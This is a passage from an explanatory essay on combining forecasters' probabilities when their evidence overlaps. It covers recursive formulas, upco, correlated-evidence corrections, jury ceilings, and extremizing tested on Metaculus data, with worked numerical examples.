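| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | 3 | Forecasters 1 and 3 |
| Report B | 2 | Forecasters 2 and 3 |
| Forecaster 1's private evidence | 2 | Forecaster 1 |
| Forecaster 2's private evidence | 1.5 | Forecaster 2 |
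| Forecaster 3's private evidence | 1 | Forecaster 3 |

Forecaster 1 has odds of 1/19 × 3 × 2 = 6/19, or 24%. Forecaster 2 has odds of 3/19, or 14%, and forecaster 3 has odds of 6/19, or 24%. Someone who had seen everything would count each item once:

1/19 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 18/19

This is a probability of 18/37, or about 49%. If we multiply the three forecasters' odds and divide out only the shared prior, we get:

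(6/19 × 3/19 × 6/19) / (1/19)² = 108/19

This is about 85%. The odds are six times too high because the calculation counts report A and report B twice each.

These forecasts have a geometric pool of 20%, as do three forecasts of 20%, and dividing out the shared prior gives about 85% in both cases. That is the right answer for three people with separate evidence, but the right answer here is 49%. We can't tell the two situations apart from the credences and the prior alone.

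### Dietrich's recursive formula

Dietrich solves the problem by asking subgroups as well as individuals for credences. Each subgroup states what its members' common evidence supports. Forecasters 1 and 3 have the published material and report A in common, which supports odds of 3/19. Forecasters 2 and 3 have the published material and report B, which supports 2/19. Forecasters 1 and 2 have only the published material in common, which supports 1/19.

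The procedure then combines opinions two at a time, multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds that their shared evidence supports.

1. Combine the evidence common to forecasters 1 and 3 with the evidence common to forecasters 2 and 3. The overlap is the published material, so the result is (3/19 × 2/19)/(1/19) = 6/19. These odds reflect the published material and both reports.
2. Combine forecasters 1 and 2. Their overlap is also the published material, so the result is (6/19 × 3/19)/(1/19) = 18/19.
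3. Add forecaster 3, who shares both reports with the other two taken together. The first step gave the odds for that overlap, so the result is (18/19 × 6/19)/(6/19) = 18/19, or 49%.

Forecaster 3 makes no difference in the last step, which is correct because forecasters 1 and 2 together already know everything forecaster 3 knows.

For three people, the steps reduce to one formula. If o13 is the odds that the common evidence of forecasters 1 and 3 supports, and so on, then:

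pooled odds = (o1 × o2 × o3 × o123) / (o12 × o13 × o23)

A private item appears once, on the top line. An item that two people share appears twice on the top and once on the bottom. An item that everyone shares appears four times on the top and three times on the bottom. Every item therefore counts once. The same pattern works for larger groups. The odds for individuals and for subgroups of three, five and so on go on the top line, and the odds for subgroups of two, four and so on go on the bottom.

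The hard part is getting the subgroup credences. A group of ten people has 1,023 possible subgroups, counting individuals and the whole group, and in the worst case each would have to supply a credence. Dietrich replies that real overlaps are often simpler. On a climate panel, for example, the physicists might share one body of evidence, the biologists another and the meteorologists a third. A panel of 20 would then need only 24 credences: one from each expert, one from each discipline and one from the whole panel. But somebody has to know that the evidence divides this way, and the members of each subgroup have to agree on what their shared evidence supports.

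### Reports from the same source that are not copies

The recursive formula assumes that each forecaster either has a piece of evidence or doesn't. But forecasters can also have different, imperfect versions of the same evidence, like the two friends who each garbled the same weather report. A common shortcut is to count each source once, but this can throw away real evidence.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested the shortcut on language models. In each of their simulated cases, two sources gave three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, and calculated the exact Bayesian answer for each case. If all three reports from one source agree, their correct weight depends on the correlation:

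| Correlation between reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Counting the source once is right only in the last row. The reports in the first row share a source label, but their errors are independent, so each should count in full.

The models answered each case with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. With a correlation of zero, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared distance from the exact answer rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error that following the rule would add to a correct answer, so they must have been very close to the right answers without it. For a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made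 answers worse when the reports were independent but improved them when the reports were copies.

The models in this experiment had a large advantage over most people who pool forecasts, because the prompt told them how strongly the reports were correlated. When the correlation is unknown, one option is to give each forecaster a weight between zero and one, but choosing the weights requires an estimate of the overlap.

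### What people have to disclose

The methods differ in how much they require of the forecasters. The last column shows each method's result for the three forecasters with reports A and B.

| Method | What forecasters disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or geometric pooling | Current credences | About 20% |
| Upco | Current credences | 1.6% |
| Dividing out a shared prior | Current credences and an agreed prior | 85% |
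| Dividing out different priors | Each person's current credence and prior | 85% |
| Recursive formula | Current credences, the shared prior and a credence for each subgroup with evidence in common | 49% |
| Circulating the subgroup evidence, then dividing out the prior | Reports A and B, followed by new credences and a new shared prior | 49% |

Neither method of dividing out priors requires people to reveal their private evidence. Dietrich regards this as a major attraction, since a person's experience may be too complex to put into words. Both methods also suit forecasters with confidential information, although anyone who sees a person's prior and current credence can work out how strong that information was.

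The recursive formula loses part of this advantage, because forecasters 1 and 3 have to discover that they both read report A and agree on what it supports. By then, it would often be easier to send the report to forecaster 2. Dietrich also suggests this solution, because evidence that everyone has seen is part of the shared prior.

If reports A and B both go to everyone, the shared prior odds rise to 6/19, a probability of 24%. Forecaster 1 moves to 39% and forecaster 2 to 32%, while forecaster 3, who had already read both reports, stays at 24%. Multiplying their odds and dividing twice by the new prior odds gives 18/19 again, or 49%, without needing any subgroup credences. The recursive formula is more useful when members of a subgroup can't pass on what they know, perhaps because it is confidential or would take years of training to explain. Both methods assume that everyone who has seen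 a report gives it the same likelihood ratio.

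## Experts who judge the same evidence separately

Experts who have all read a report can still disagree about how strongly it supports a conclusion. If each works this out alone, their judgements may be independent even though their evidence is the same. Agreement among them is then a reason to think they have judged the evidence correctly, but they could all still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

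It isn't always clear whether two people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male while the other is 90% confident. They may be responding to different features of the chick, in which case their evidence is partly separate.

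### A coin drawn from an urn

An urn contains some fair coins and some biased coins that land heads two times in three. Two people know this, but not how many of each type there are. They draw one coin, which they will toss tomorrow. Each person has separate evidence about which type it is, and each gives heads a probability of 60%.

Multiplying their odds of heads gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. That can't be right, because even someone certain that the coin was biased would give heads only 67%.

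The mistake is to treat the reports as conditionally independent given the result of the toss. Suppose we somehow knew that the coin would land heads. One person's report would still help us predict the other's, because both depend on the coin's type. Once we know the type, this correlation disappears, so it makes sense to pool their credences about the type instead. If b is a person's credence that the coin is biased, then:

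60% = b × 2/3 + (1 − b) × 1/2

This gives b = 60%, which happens to be the same as the probability of heads. Upco raises the probability that the coin is biased to 69%, so the probability of heads is:

0.69 × 2/3 + 0.31 × 1/2 = 61.5%

Easwaran and colleagues recommend this method, although they print the answer as 63%. Agreement still raises the forecast, but only by 1.5 percentage points. Ten people at 60% would bring it to 66.4%, and it could never exceed two-thirds, however many people agreed.

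### Two meteorologists

The same method works when people share all their evidence but are unsure what it supports. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data, which they know support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain tomorrow. Each separately concludes that the right figure is 60% and is 75% confident that they read the data correctly. Each therefore gives rain a probability of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

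Both give odds of 3 to 1 that the data support 60%. Multiplying these gives 9 to 1, or 90%, and the probability of rain becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. Multiplying their odds of rain directly would give 59.9%. The two methods are close for two people, but they soon separate:

| Meteorologists who each say 55% | Pooling their readings of the data | Multiplying their odds of rain |
|---|---|---|
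| 2 | 58% | 59.9% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 65% |
| 10 | just under 60% | 88% |

Linear and geometric pooling would leave the forecast at 55% in every row. That is too cautious if the meteorologists' mistakes are independent, since ten people are unlikely to all misread the data in the same way. But once we are sure that the data support 60%, further agreement should not change the forecast.

Forecasts from two meteorologists who disagree are harder to pool, because we can't tell from a forecast alone how its author reached it. Suppose one says 55% and the other 45%. If they favor opposite readings of the data, each with 75% confidence, their opinions cancel out and the pooled forecast is 50%. But the first might be certain that the data support exactly 55%, while the second thinks there is a one-third chance that they support 55% and a two-thirds chance that they support 40%. Then the pooled forecast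 is 55%, because the first meteorologist has ruled out 40%.

This approach assumes that there is a right answer about what the data support. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a strong version of that assumption, the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim. Permissivists reject it and think that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If they are right, the meteorologists might agree only because their teachers gave them the same standards. A meteorologist can partly avoid this problem by checking how often it has rained on days with similar data, but that isn't possible for an event with no close precedents.

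### Splitting a restaurant bill

Shared evidence can sometimes support 100% confidence. In a well-known example from Christensen, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and divide the total equally. One of them works out in his head that they owe $43 each, and another gets $45. They have the same evidence because everyone can see the bill, and it logically settles the answer, so anyone who has read it correctly knows the right amount.

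Easwaran and colleagues therefore think multiplying directly is reasonable in this case, as long as one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose two of the friends are each 80% confident that the share is $43, and each gives 5% to each of four other amounts. Multiplying their probabilities for each amount and rescaling gives $43 a probability of 98.5%. This seems right for people who calculated separately. But if both forgot the tip, they would agree on about $36, and multiplying would make them almost certain of the wrong answer.

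Upco also assumes that if someone gives two amounts the same probability, her report is equally likely whichever of them is correct. Suppose a friend gives 90% to $385, 5% to $386 and 5% to $44. A small slip could easily make someone confident of $385 when the true share is $386, but it is much harder to see how she could become confident of $385 when the true share is $44. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that upco is safer when the possible amounts are close together, say from $40 to $45, so that no wrong answer is much easier to reach than another.

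### Choosing the hypotheses

Upco can give different results for the same people's opinions, depending on the partition. In the urn example, pooling over heads and tails gives heads 69%, and pooling over the types of coin gives 61.5%. Combining the two questions gives four hypotheses. Each person gives 40% to a biased coin landing heads and 20% to each of the other three. Upco over all four gives heads 71%, which is even further above the ceiling.

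Sometimes the finer partition is the better choice, as another example from Easwaran and colleagues shows. You have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a probability of 1/365. Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, and gives each a probability of 50%. If you use only the hypotheses "April 8" and "not April 8", her 50% counts as no evidence under upco, and you stay at 1/365. If you did the same for every day of the year, you would end with 1/365 for each of the two days she named and zero for all the others. Those probabilities sum to less than 1%. Using all 365 days as separate hypotheses gives the sensible answer of 50% for each of the two days.

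The paper gives a condition under which the coarser partition is better:

P(report | finer hypothesis) = P(report | coarser hypothesis that contains it)

The person must be equally likely to give the same report whichever of the finer hypotheses is true, once we know which coarser one is. The urn meets this condition because, given the type of coin, tomorrow's result makes no difference to what anyone says today. Upco over the four combined hypotheses violates it. Each person gave 40% to a biased coin landing heads and 20% to a biased coin landing tails, so Upco treats the report as twice as likely if a biased coin is going to land heads, as though the person had information about the toss itself.

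Merging all the days except April 8 into "not April 8" violates the condition, because Alice is much more likely to give her report if Bob was born on April 9 than if he was born on December 25.

If the condition holds, we lose nothing by pooling over the coarser partition. Easwaran and colleagues prove that updating on the report for the coarser hypotheses alone, then dividing each new probability among the finer ones in the same ratios as before, gives the same result as using Bayes' theorem on the finer hypotheses. Pettigrew and Weisberg rely on a similar condition when they extend a pooled opinion about one election to beliefs about others.

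For example, suppose you are walking in the woods with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. You see a tree in the distance that could be a beech, an elm, a fir or a spruce. You assume that Putnam can't tell firs from spruces either, but that he can tell a conifer from a deciduous tree.

| | Beech | Elm | Fir | Spruce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
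| Putnam | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Upco over all four trees | 69% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Upco over deciduous trees and conifers | 67% | 11% | 7% | 15% |

You thought that a spruce was twice as likely as a fir. Pooling over all four trees reverses that order because of Putnam's opinion, even though he can't tell the two apart. Pooling over the coarser partition uses what Putnam knows and keeps a spruce twice as likely as a fir.

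The condition is helpful, but it doesn't settle every case. Putnam might have a slight ability to recognise a fir, in which case neither partition would be exactly right. We also have to know what a person's opinion is sensitive to, and we can't learn that from their probabilities alone.

### The chance of heads and the next toss

The difference between a chance and a single outcome also explains why upco can combine the evidence from private coin tosses when it pools people's credences about the bias, but not when it pools their forecasts for the next toss. Suppose two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each then gets 15 heads in 20 tosses of the same coin. Someone who starts this way and sees h heads in n tosses should give heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so each person says 16/22, or 73%. Together they have seen 30 heads in 40 tosses, which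 supports 31/42, or 74%. Applying upco to their forecasts would give 88%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg supply the correct formula for two people who have each seen n tosses:

pooled probability = average probability × (n + 2)/(n + 1) − 1/(2(n + 1))

With one toss each, the formula gives 75%, the right answer for Neyman's two practice flips. As n grows, the formula approaches the plain average. After thousands of tosses, each person knows the coin's bias accurately, so hearing the same figure from someone else hardly changes the forecast. Even someone who knew the bias exactly would be uncertain about the next toss. There can therefore also be a limit to how confident separate evidence can make a forecast, if that evidence only helps estimate the event's chance.

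### A ceiling on what a jury can show

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List prove a similar result for groups of any size. Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors' votes are independent once we know whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List argue that this is usually false in a courtroom. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty, but the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. We should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too.

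They assume instead that the votes are independent once we know what evidence the court heard, and that each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer will still be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, and that each juror has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. If every juror votes for guilt, the probability of guilt is:

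| Jurors | Shared evidence, read separately | Votes treated as independent given guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 89% | 96% |
| 12 | 90% | over 99.999% |

The second juror's vote adds a lot of information because the first juror might have misread the evidence, but the twelfth juror's vote adds almost none. If a conviction required a probability above 95%, even a unanimous vote from ten million jurors wouldn't be enough.

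The ceiling assumes that the jurors make independent mistakes, so the real value of their agreement could be lower still. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that anything affecting several jurors at once, such as an overheated courtroom, can make their votes correlated. They also describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. A juror will rarely get this case right, and perhaps only by not paying attention. Adding careful jurors would make a wrongful conviction more likely.

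### When three readings of the evidence agree on 20%

Suppose now that our three forecasters at 20% have seen exactly the same evidence and have judged it independently. Whether their agreement should raise or lower the forecast depends on what else they thought the evidence might support. Two possibilities are:

| What the evidence might support | Each forecaster's credence in the higher figure | Pooled probability of the event |
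|---|---|---|
| 5% or 30% | 60% | 24% |
| 5% or 80% | 20% | 6% |

In both rows, each forecaster gives the event 20%. In the first row, all three lean towards the higher figure, so their agreement strengthens the case for it. In the second row, all three lean towards the lower figure, and the pooled probability falls to just above 5%.

These calculations treat the two figures as equally likely before anyone judges the evidence. If all three experts in the second row had instead started with a 20% credence that the evidence supports the higher figure, their judgements would have added nothing. Dividing out that shared starting credence would leave the pooled forecast at 20%.

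Multiplying the forecasters' odds for the event itself gives 1.5%, and dividing out a shared prior of 5% gives 85%. Both results lie outside the range that the evidence could support in either row. To calculate the right answer, we would need each forecaster to report which probabilities the evidence might support and how likely each one is, as well as the final 20%.

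## What to do when the amount of overlap is unknown

People who pool forecasts often know that the forecasters share some evidence, but not how much. For the three forecasters at 20% with a shared prior of 5%, the pooled forecast should be 85% if the rest of their evidence is separate, but 20% if it is all the same. To find the answers in between, we need a measure of partial overlap, usually a correlation.

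### A formula for correlated evidence

Suppose each of n forecasters has seen a signal, a number that tends to be higher if the event is going to happen. Every signal has a normal distribution with the same variance, v, and a mean of m if the event will happen and −m if it won't. Once we know whether the event will happen, any two signals have a correlation of r.

The log likelihood ratio of a single signal x comes from the formula for the normal distribution:

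[(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2v = 2mx / v

For the whole group, we need only the average signal. The gaps between the signals have the same distribution whether or not the event will happen, and they are independent of the average, so they add no evidence. The average has a mean of m or −m, like a single signal, but its variance is:

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Putting the average signal and its variance into the formula for a single signal gives:

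joint log likelihood ratio = (sum of the individual log likelihood ratios) / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Adding this to the prior log odds gives the pooled log odds. As before, a forecaster's log likelihood ratio is their log odds minus the prior log odds.

If r is 0, the divisor is 1, and we multiply everyone's odds and divide out the shared prior. If r is 1, the divisor is n, and we get the plain average of the log odds. With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2. Each of our forecasters has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so the pooled odds are 1/19 × 4.75^(3/2), or about 0.54, which is a probability of 35%.

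Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives this rule from a more general model in which experts can also differ in accuracy and in how closely they are correlated. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) had already developed a normal model of dependent sources and found that the combined opinion was quite sensitive to the dependence. Bordley's *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982) derives a multiplicative formula from axioms. Under the rule, each exponent in that formula should be 1/[1 + (n − 1)r] for equally good forecasters.

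The table shows the pooled probability when everyone says 20% and the shared prior is 5%.

| Correlation | Three forecasters | Ten forecasters | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 99.9997% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 99.5% | 99.9997% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 47% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

### The effective number of forecasters

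The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters who would carry as much evidence as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For any positive correlation r, the equivalent number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1/r. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand forecasters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, ten forecasters are equivalent to only about five independent ones.

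Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the equivalent limits for estimates of a quantity and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, discuss how much an extra expert adds when correlated with the existing ones, which is usually very little. With a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh forecaster raises the effective number of forecasters from 1.82 to 1.83.

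*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the sources of correlation between experts' opinions. Experts who rely on different facts can still have correlated opinions when the facts themselves are correlated. If they rely on the same facts and weigh them in the same way, their opinions differ only by random error.

Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu describe 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60, so the 13 would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

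We can't put such figures straight into the formula, because r is the correlation that remains once we know the outcome. Good forecasters also agree because their evidence reflects the same facts, so the correlation between their forecasts will tend to overstate r. For yes-or-no questions, it would be better to measure the correlation between the forecasters' log odds separately for past questions on which the event happened and for those on which it didn't.

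Estimating the correlation takes a lot of data. If we estimate a correlation of 0.5 from 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. For our three forecasters, the pooled probability could then be anywhere between 25% and 76%. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests that such estimation errors are one reason simple methods perform well compared with methods that try to account for skill and correlation.

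The formula also assumes that the signals are normally distributed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment on language models, each report was either right or wrong, and three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.7 independent ones. The formula gives 1.9, which is close enough for most purposes, given how little we usually know about r.

To test the effect of ignoring correlation, Kahn simulated ten calibrated experts on 500 yes-or-no events, with a correlation of 0, 0.2 or 0.5. Multiplying their odds was as good as the full model when the correlation was zero, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Averaging probabilities did significantly worse than the full model when the correlation was low, but about as well when it was 0.5. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so averaging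 them loses little.

If we can choose whom to ask, it can be worth giving up some accuracy for independence. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Robin Hogarth for how well the average of several experts' estimates correlates with the truth. Suppose two experts' estimates each correlate 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with each other. If we add a third expert just like them, the average correlates 0.54 with the truth. If the third expert instead correlates only 0.4 with the truth, but 0.2 with the other two, the average correlates 0.60 with the truth.

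### Extremizing with a fitted factor

We can rewrite the formula for correlated evidence using the average of the log odds:

pooled log odds = prior log odds + k × (average log odds − prior log odds)

Here k is the effective number of forecasters. This is a form of extremizing that moves the forecast away from the prior by a factor of k. Since r is hard to estimate, many researchers look directly for the factor that would have worked best on past questions. They usually leave out the prior, which is equivalent to setting it to 50%.

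Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested this on forecasts by more than 1,300 people for 69 questions about geopolitics. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The average of the log odds beat both the average probability and the median, and extremizing it improved the score further.

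The best factor was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92, which is a wide range. If the average of the log odds corresponds to 20%, a factor of 1.16 moves it to 17% and a factor of 3.92 moves it to 0.4%. The test gives good reason to extremize forecasts from that kind of crowd, but much less guidance on how much to extremize them.

Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several ways of correcting forecasts for miscalibration. The best of their simpler models corrected each person's forecast and then averaged the log odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. A more complex model that allowed for differences between individuals improved the score by 28.2%, but beat simple averaging on slightly fewer questions.

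These results don't show how much of the improvement came from combining separate evidence, because extremizing also corrects for underconfidence. In Kahn's model, if we should multiply a forecaster's log odds by c when we hear only that forecaster, the right factor for the group is c times the effective number. A factor of 2 would therefore be right both for three calibrated forecasters with a correlation of 0.25 and for any number of forecasters who share all their evidence but report only half the log odds it supports.

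The reason for the factor matters when we apply it to a new group. If three calibrated forecasters become ten, with the same correlation, the factor should rise from 2 to about 3. If the forecasters are instead underconfident and share the same evidence, it should stay at 2 as the group grows, but fall to 1 if we train them to be well calibrated.

In *Extremizing with the logistic model*, Moss (2023) gives a simple explanation for extremizing that doesn't require forecasters to have separate evidence. In his model, forecasters use only some of the available evidence, so their log odds are on average a fraction of what they should be. Dividing the average log odds by that fraction corrects the forecast. For example, if people use about 58% of the evidence, the average is multiplied by 1.73. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on everyone falling short by a similar proportion. People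 can also make too much of the evidence, in which case extremizing would make the forecast worse.

It is also risky to choose a method because it happened to do well on one set of questions. The Good Judgment Project, a research group in a US government forecasting tournament, had a successful rule that gave some forecasters more weight and then extremized the result. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that the researchers selected this rule after the fact. With many candidate rules, the one that looks best will have done well partly by luck.

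A track record can also help us decide how much to trust each forecaster. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a method for learning each forecaster's weight in an average of log odds. If the forecasters are calibrated, the method's average score over many questions approaches that of the best fixed weights. Without that condition, a forecaster could give a tiny probability to an event that then happens, and the group might never recover from the loss. But the weights sum to one, so on yes-or-no questions the method can't strengthen a forecast that everyone agrees on.

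### Evidence that is worth more in combination

The formula for correlated evidence ranges from multiplication to averaging. The right answer often lies between the two, but not always.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) proposes a general model in which an event depends on the total of many pieces of information and each forecaster sees some of them. In this model, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

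Suppose an event happens if the sum of independent pieces of information is above zero, and three forecasters who each see a fifth of the pieces all say 70%. The pooled forecast should be 70% if they all saw the same fifth, and about 99% if they saw three different fifths. Upco gives only 93% in the second case.

Upco gives too low a figure because the pieces of information are independent only until we know the outcome. If the total is above zero and one part of it is low, the other parts are likely to be high. The forecasters' evidence is therefore negatively correlated once we know that the event happened. In the formula for correlated evidence, a negative r makes the effective number larger than n.

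The right pooled forecast can even fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, A, B, C and D, at random. An event has a 90% chance of happening if the card is A or D, and a 10% chance if it is B or C. One forecaster learns that the card is A or B, and another learns that it is A or C. Each gives the event 50%, but together they know that the card is A, so the pooled forecast should be 90%. If we swapped the two chances, both forecasters would still say 50%, but the right answer would be 10%. This adapts an example that Satopää and colleagues use to show that independent observations don't determine how we should pool the forecasts.

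### A guarantee for the worst case

If we don't know how the evidence overlaps, we could look for a rule that does reasonably well however it overlaps. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) takes this approach. An aggregator has to estimate a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, from several experts' estimates. The aggregator chooses a rule, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the experts' evidence to make the rule do as badly as possible.

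Without some restriction, the adversary would win easily, since every rule fails on the card example. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts' evidence is "projective substitutes". Roughly, each additional piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. More precisely, if everyone learns what one of the experts knows, any set of experts must be able to predict the conclusion of any other set at least as well as before. The card example violates this condition because each forecaster's evidence is valuable only in combination.

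They compare each rule with someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it fits together. They measure the share of that person's improvement on the prior, in expected squared error, that the rule is guaranteed to achieve. With three experts, trusting one at random guarantees 33%. Averaging their estimates guarantees 52%. If the aggregator knows the prior, averaging and then moving the result away from the prior guarantees 60%. With seven experts, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%.

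The recommended factor depends on the number of experts and approaches the square root of 3 (about 1.73) for large groups. If the prior is unknown, no rule can guarantee much better results than averaging.

These guarantees are modest because the adversary has so much freedom. Suppose the only thing we don't know is whether ten experts have identical signals or independent ones. The right factor is 1 if the signals are identical and 10 if they are independent. The best fixed compromise is about 1.8, which achieves only 33% of the possible improvement in either case. For three experts, the best compromise is 1.5. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.3%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.5 gives a forecast of 0.5%.

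The guarantee is a good argument for moderate extremizing when we know the prior and little else. But it protects against the worst case, so a different factor may be better in typical cases. The proof also covers only squared error in estimates of a quantity, so applying the factor to log odds is a reasonable guess that we have to test on real forecasts.

### Extremizing away from 50% or from the prior

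The choice of starting point can matter more than the choice of factor. For the three forecasters at 20%, a factor of 1.73 gives:

| Starting point | Calculation in log odds | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 + 1.73 × (−1.39 − 0) | 8% |
| 20% | −1.39 + 1.73 × 0 | 20% |
| 5% | −2.94 + 1.73 × (−1.39 + 2.94) | 44% |

The starting point is the break-even point, so the last row is the sensible choice here. The usual method moves the forecast for an unlikely event the wrong way if the forecasters' private evidence made them think the event more likely.

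A fixed starting point also breaks external Bayesianity, which requires that shared evidence have the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. The average log odds of the forecasters at 10% and 50% correspond to 25%. If we extremize this away from 50% by a factor of 1.73, we get 13%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 6 then raises it to 47%. If both forecasters instead read the report before we pool, their average log odds correspond to 67%, and extremizing raises this to 77%. The report should multiply the pooled odds by 6, but here it multiplies them by 6^1.73, or about 22.

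As when we divide out a shared prior, we can avoid this by also updating the starting point, from 50% to 86%. Extremizing the 67% away from 86% gives 47%, the same as before. Kahn explains this in terms of weights. If the forecasters' weights sum to 1.73, the prior has a weight of −0.73. Together the weights total 1, so evidence that changes the prior and all the forecasts equally counts once.

### Extremizing on Metaculus

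The table shows how the methods performed on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. All the methods give more weight to recent forecasts. The log score is the average logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better, as with the Brier score.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
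| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50% by a factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factor of 1.55 was close to the best possible for these questions, but Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did just as well without any fitting. This makes it less likely that the benefit of extremizing was due to overfitting.

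Starting from 36%, the proportion of questions on which the event happened, did better still. Nobody could have known the exact figure in advance, so the test slightly favors the method, although the proportion seems to have been fairly stable over time. The result supports the argument for extremizing away from a prior. But 36% is an average over questions on many subjects. For a question about an unlikely disaster, the forecasters' shared evidence might support a much lower figure, which would make 36% a poor starting point.

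Extremizing doesn't always help. On about 850 Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score very slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. Strong extremizing greatly increases the log score's penalty for a crowd's mistakes. A factor of 2.5 turns 90% into 99.6%, so if the event doesn't happen, the penalty rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

The right factor can also change with the crowd. Metaculus forecasters tended to be underconfident before 2020 and were better calibrated afterwards, so a factor that suited the earlier questions could easily be too large for the later ones. This is a serious objection to borrowing a factor from an old dataset, especially if the new forecasters know about the old ones' mistakes.

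Giving recent forecasts more weight also improved the log score more than extremizing did. Without the extra weight, the average of the log odds had a log score of 0.410. Adding the weight improved this by 0.040, and extremizing by a factor of 1.55 improved it by a further 0.020.

The fitted factor gives a rough idea of how much these crowds had in common. A typical question had about 78 forecasters. If they were calibrated and started from 50%, an effective number of 1.55 would mean a correlation of about 0.64. If they were underconfident, part of the factor corrected for that, and the correlation must have been higher. Upco would have used a factor of 78. For crowds like these, plain averaging is much closer to the best rule than plain multiplication is.

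That doesn't settle how to pool forecasts from a small panel of specialists. They may have done separate research, whereas many people on a public platform have read the same news and can see the crowd's current forecast.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

Another way to learn about overlap is to ask the forecasters. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's. Someone with a lot of private information should expect the others' estimates to differ from their own, while someone who thinks everybody has seen the same evidence should expect them to be similar.

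Suppose a crowd is estimating the attendance at this year's town fair. They all know that 1,000 people came last year, and each has also made a separate observation of this year's fair. The true figure is 1,400, and the observations are right on average, but everyone gives equal weight to last year's figure and their own observation. Their estimates therefore average 1,200. Asking more people wouldn't help, because they would all give the same weight to last year's figure.

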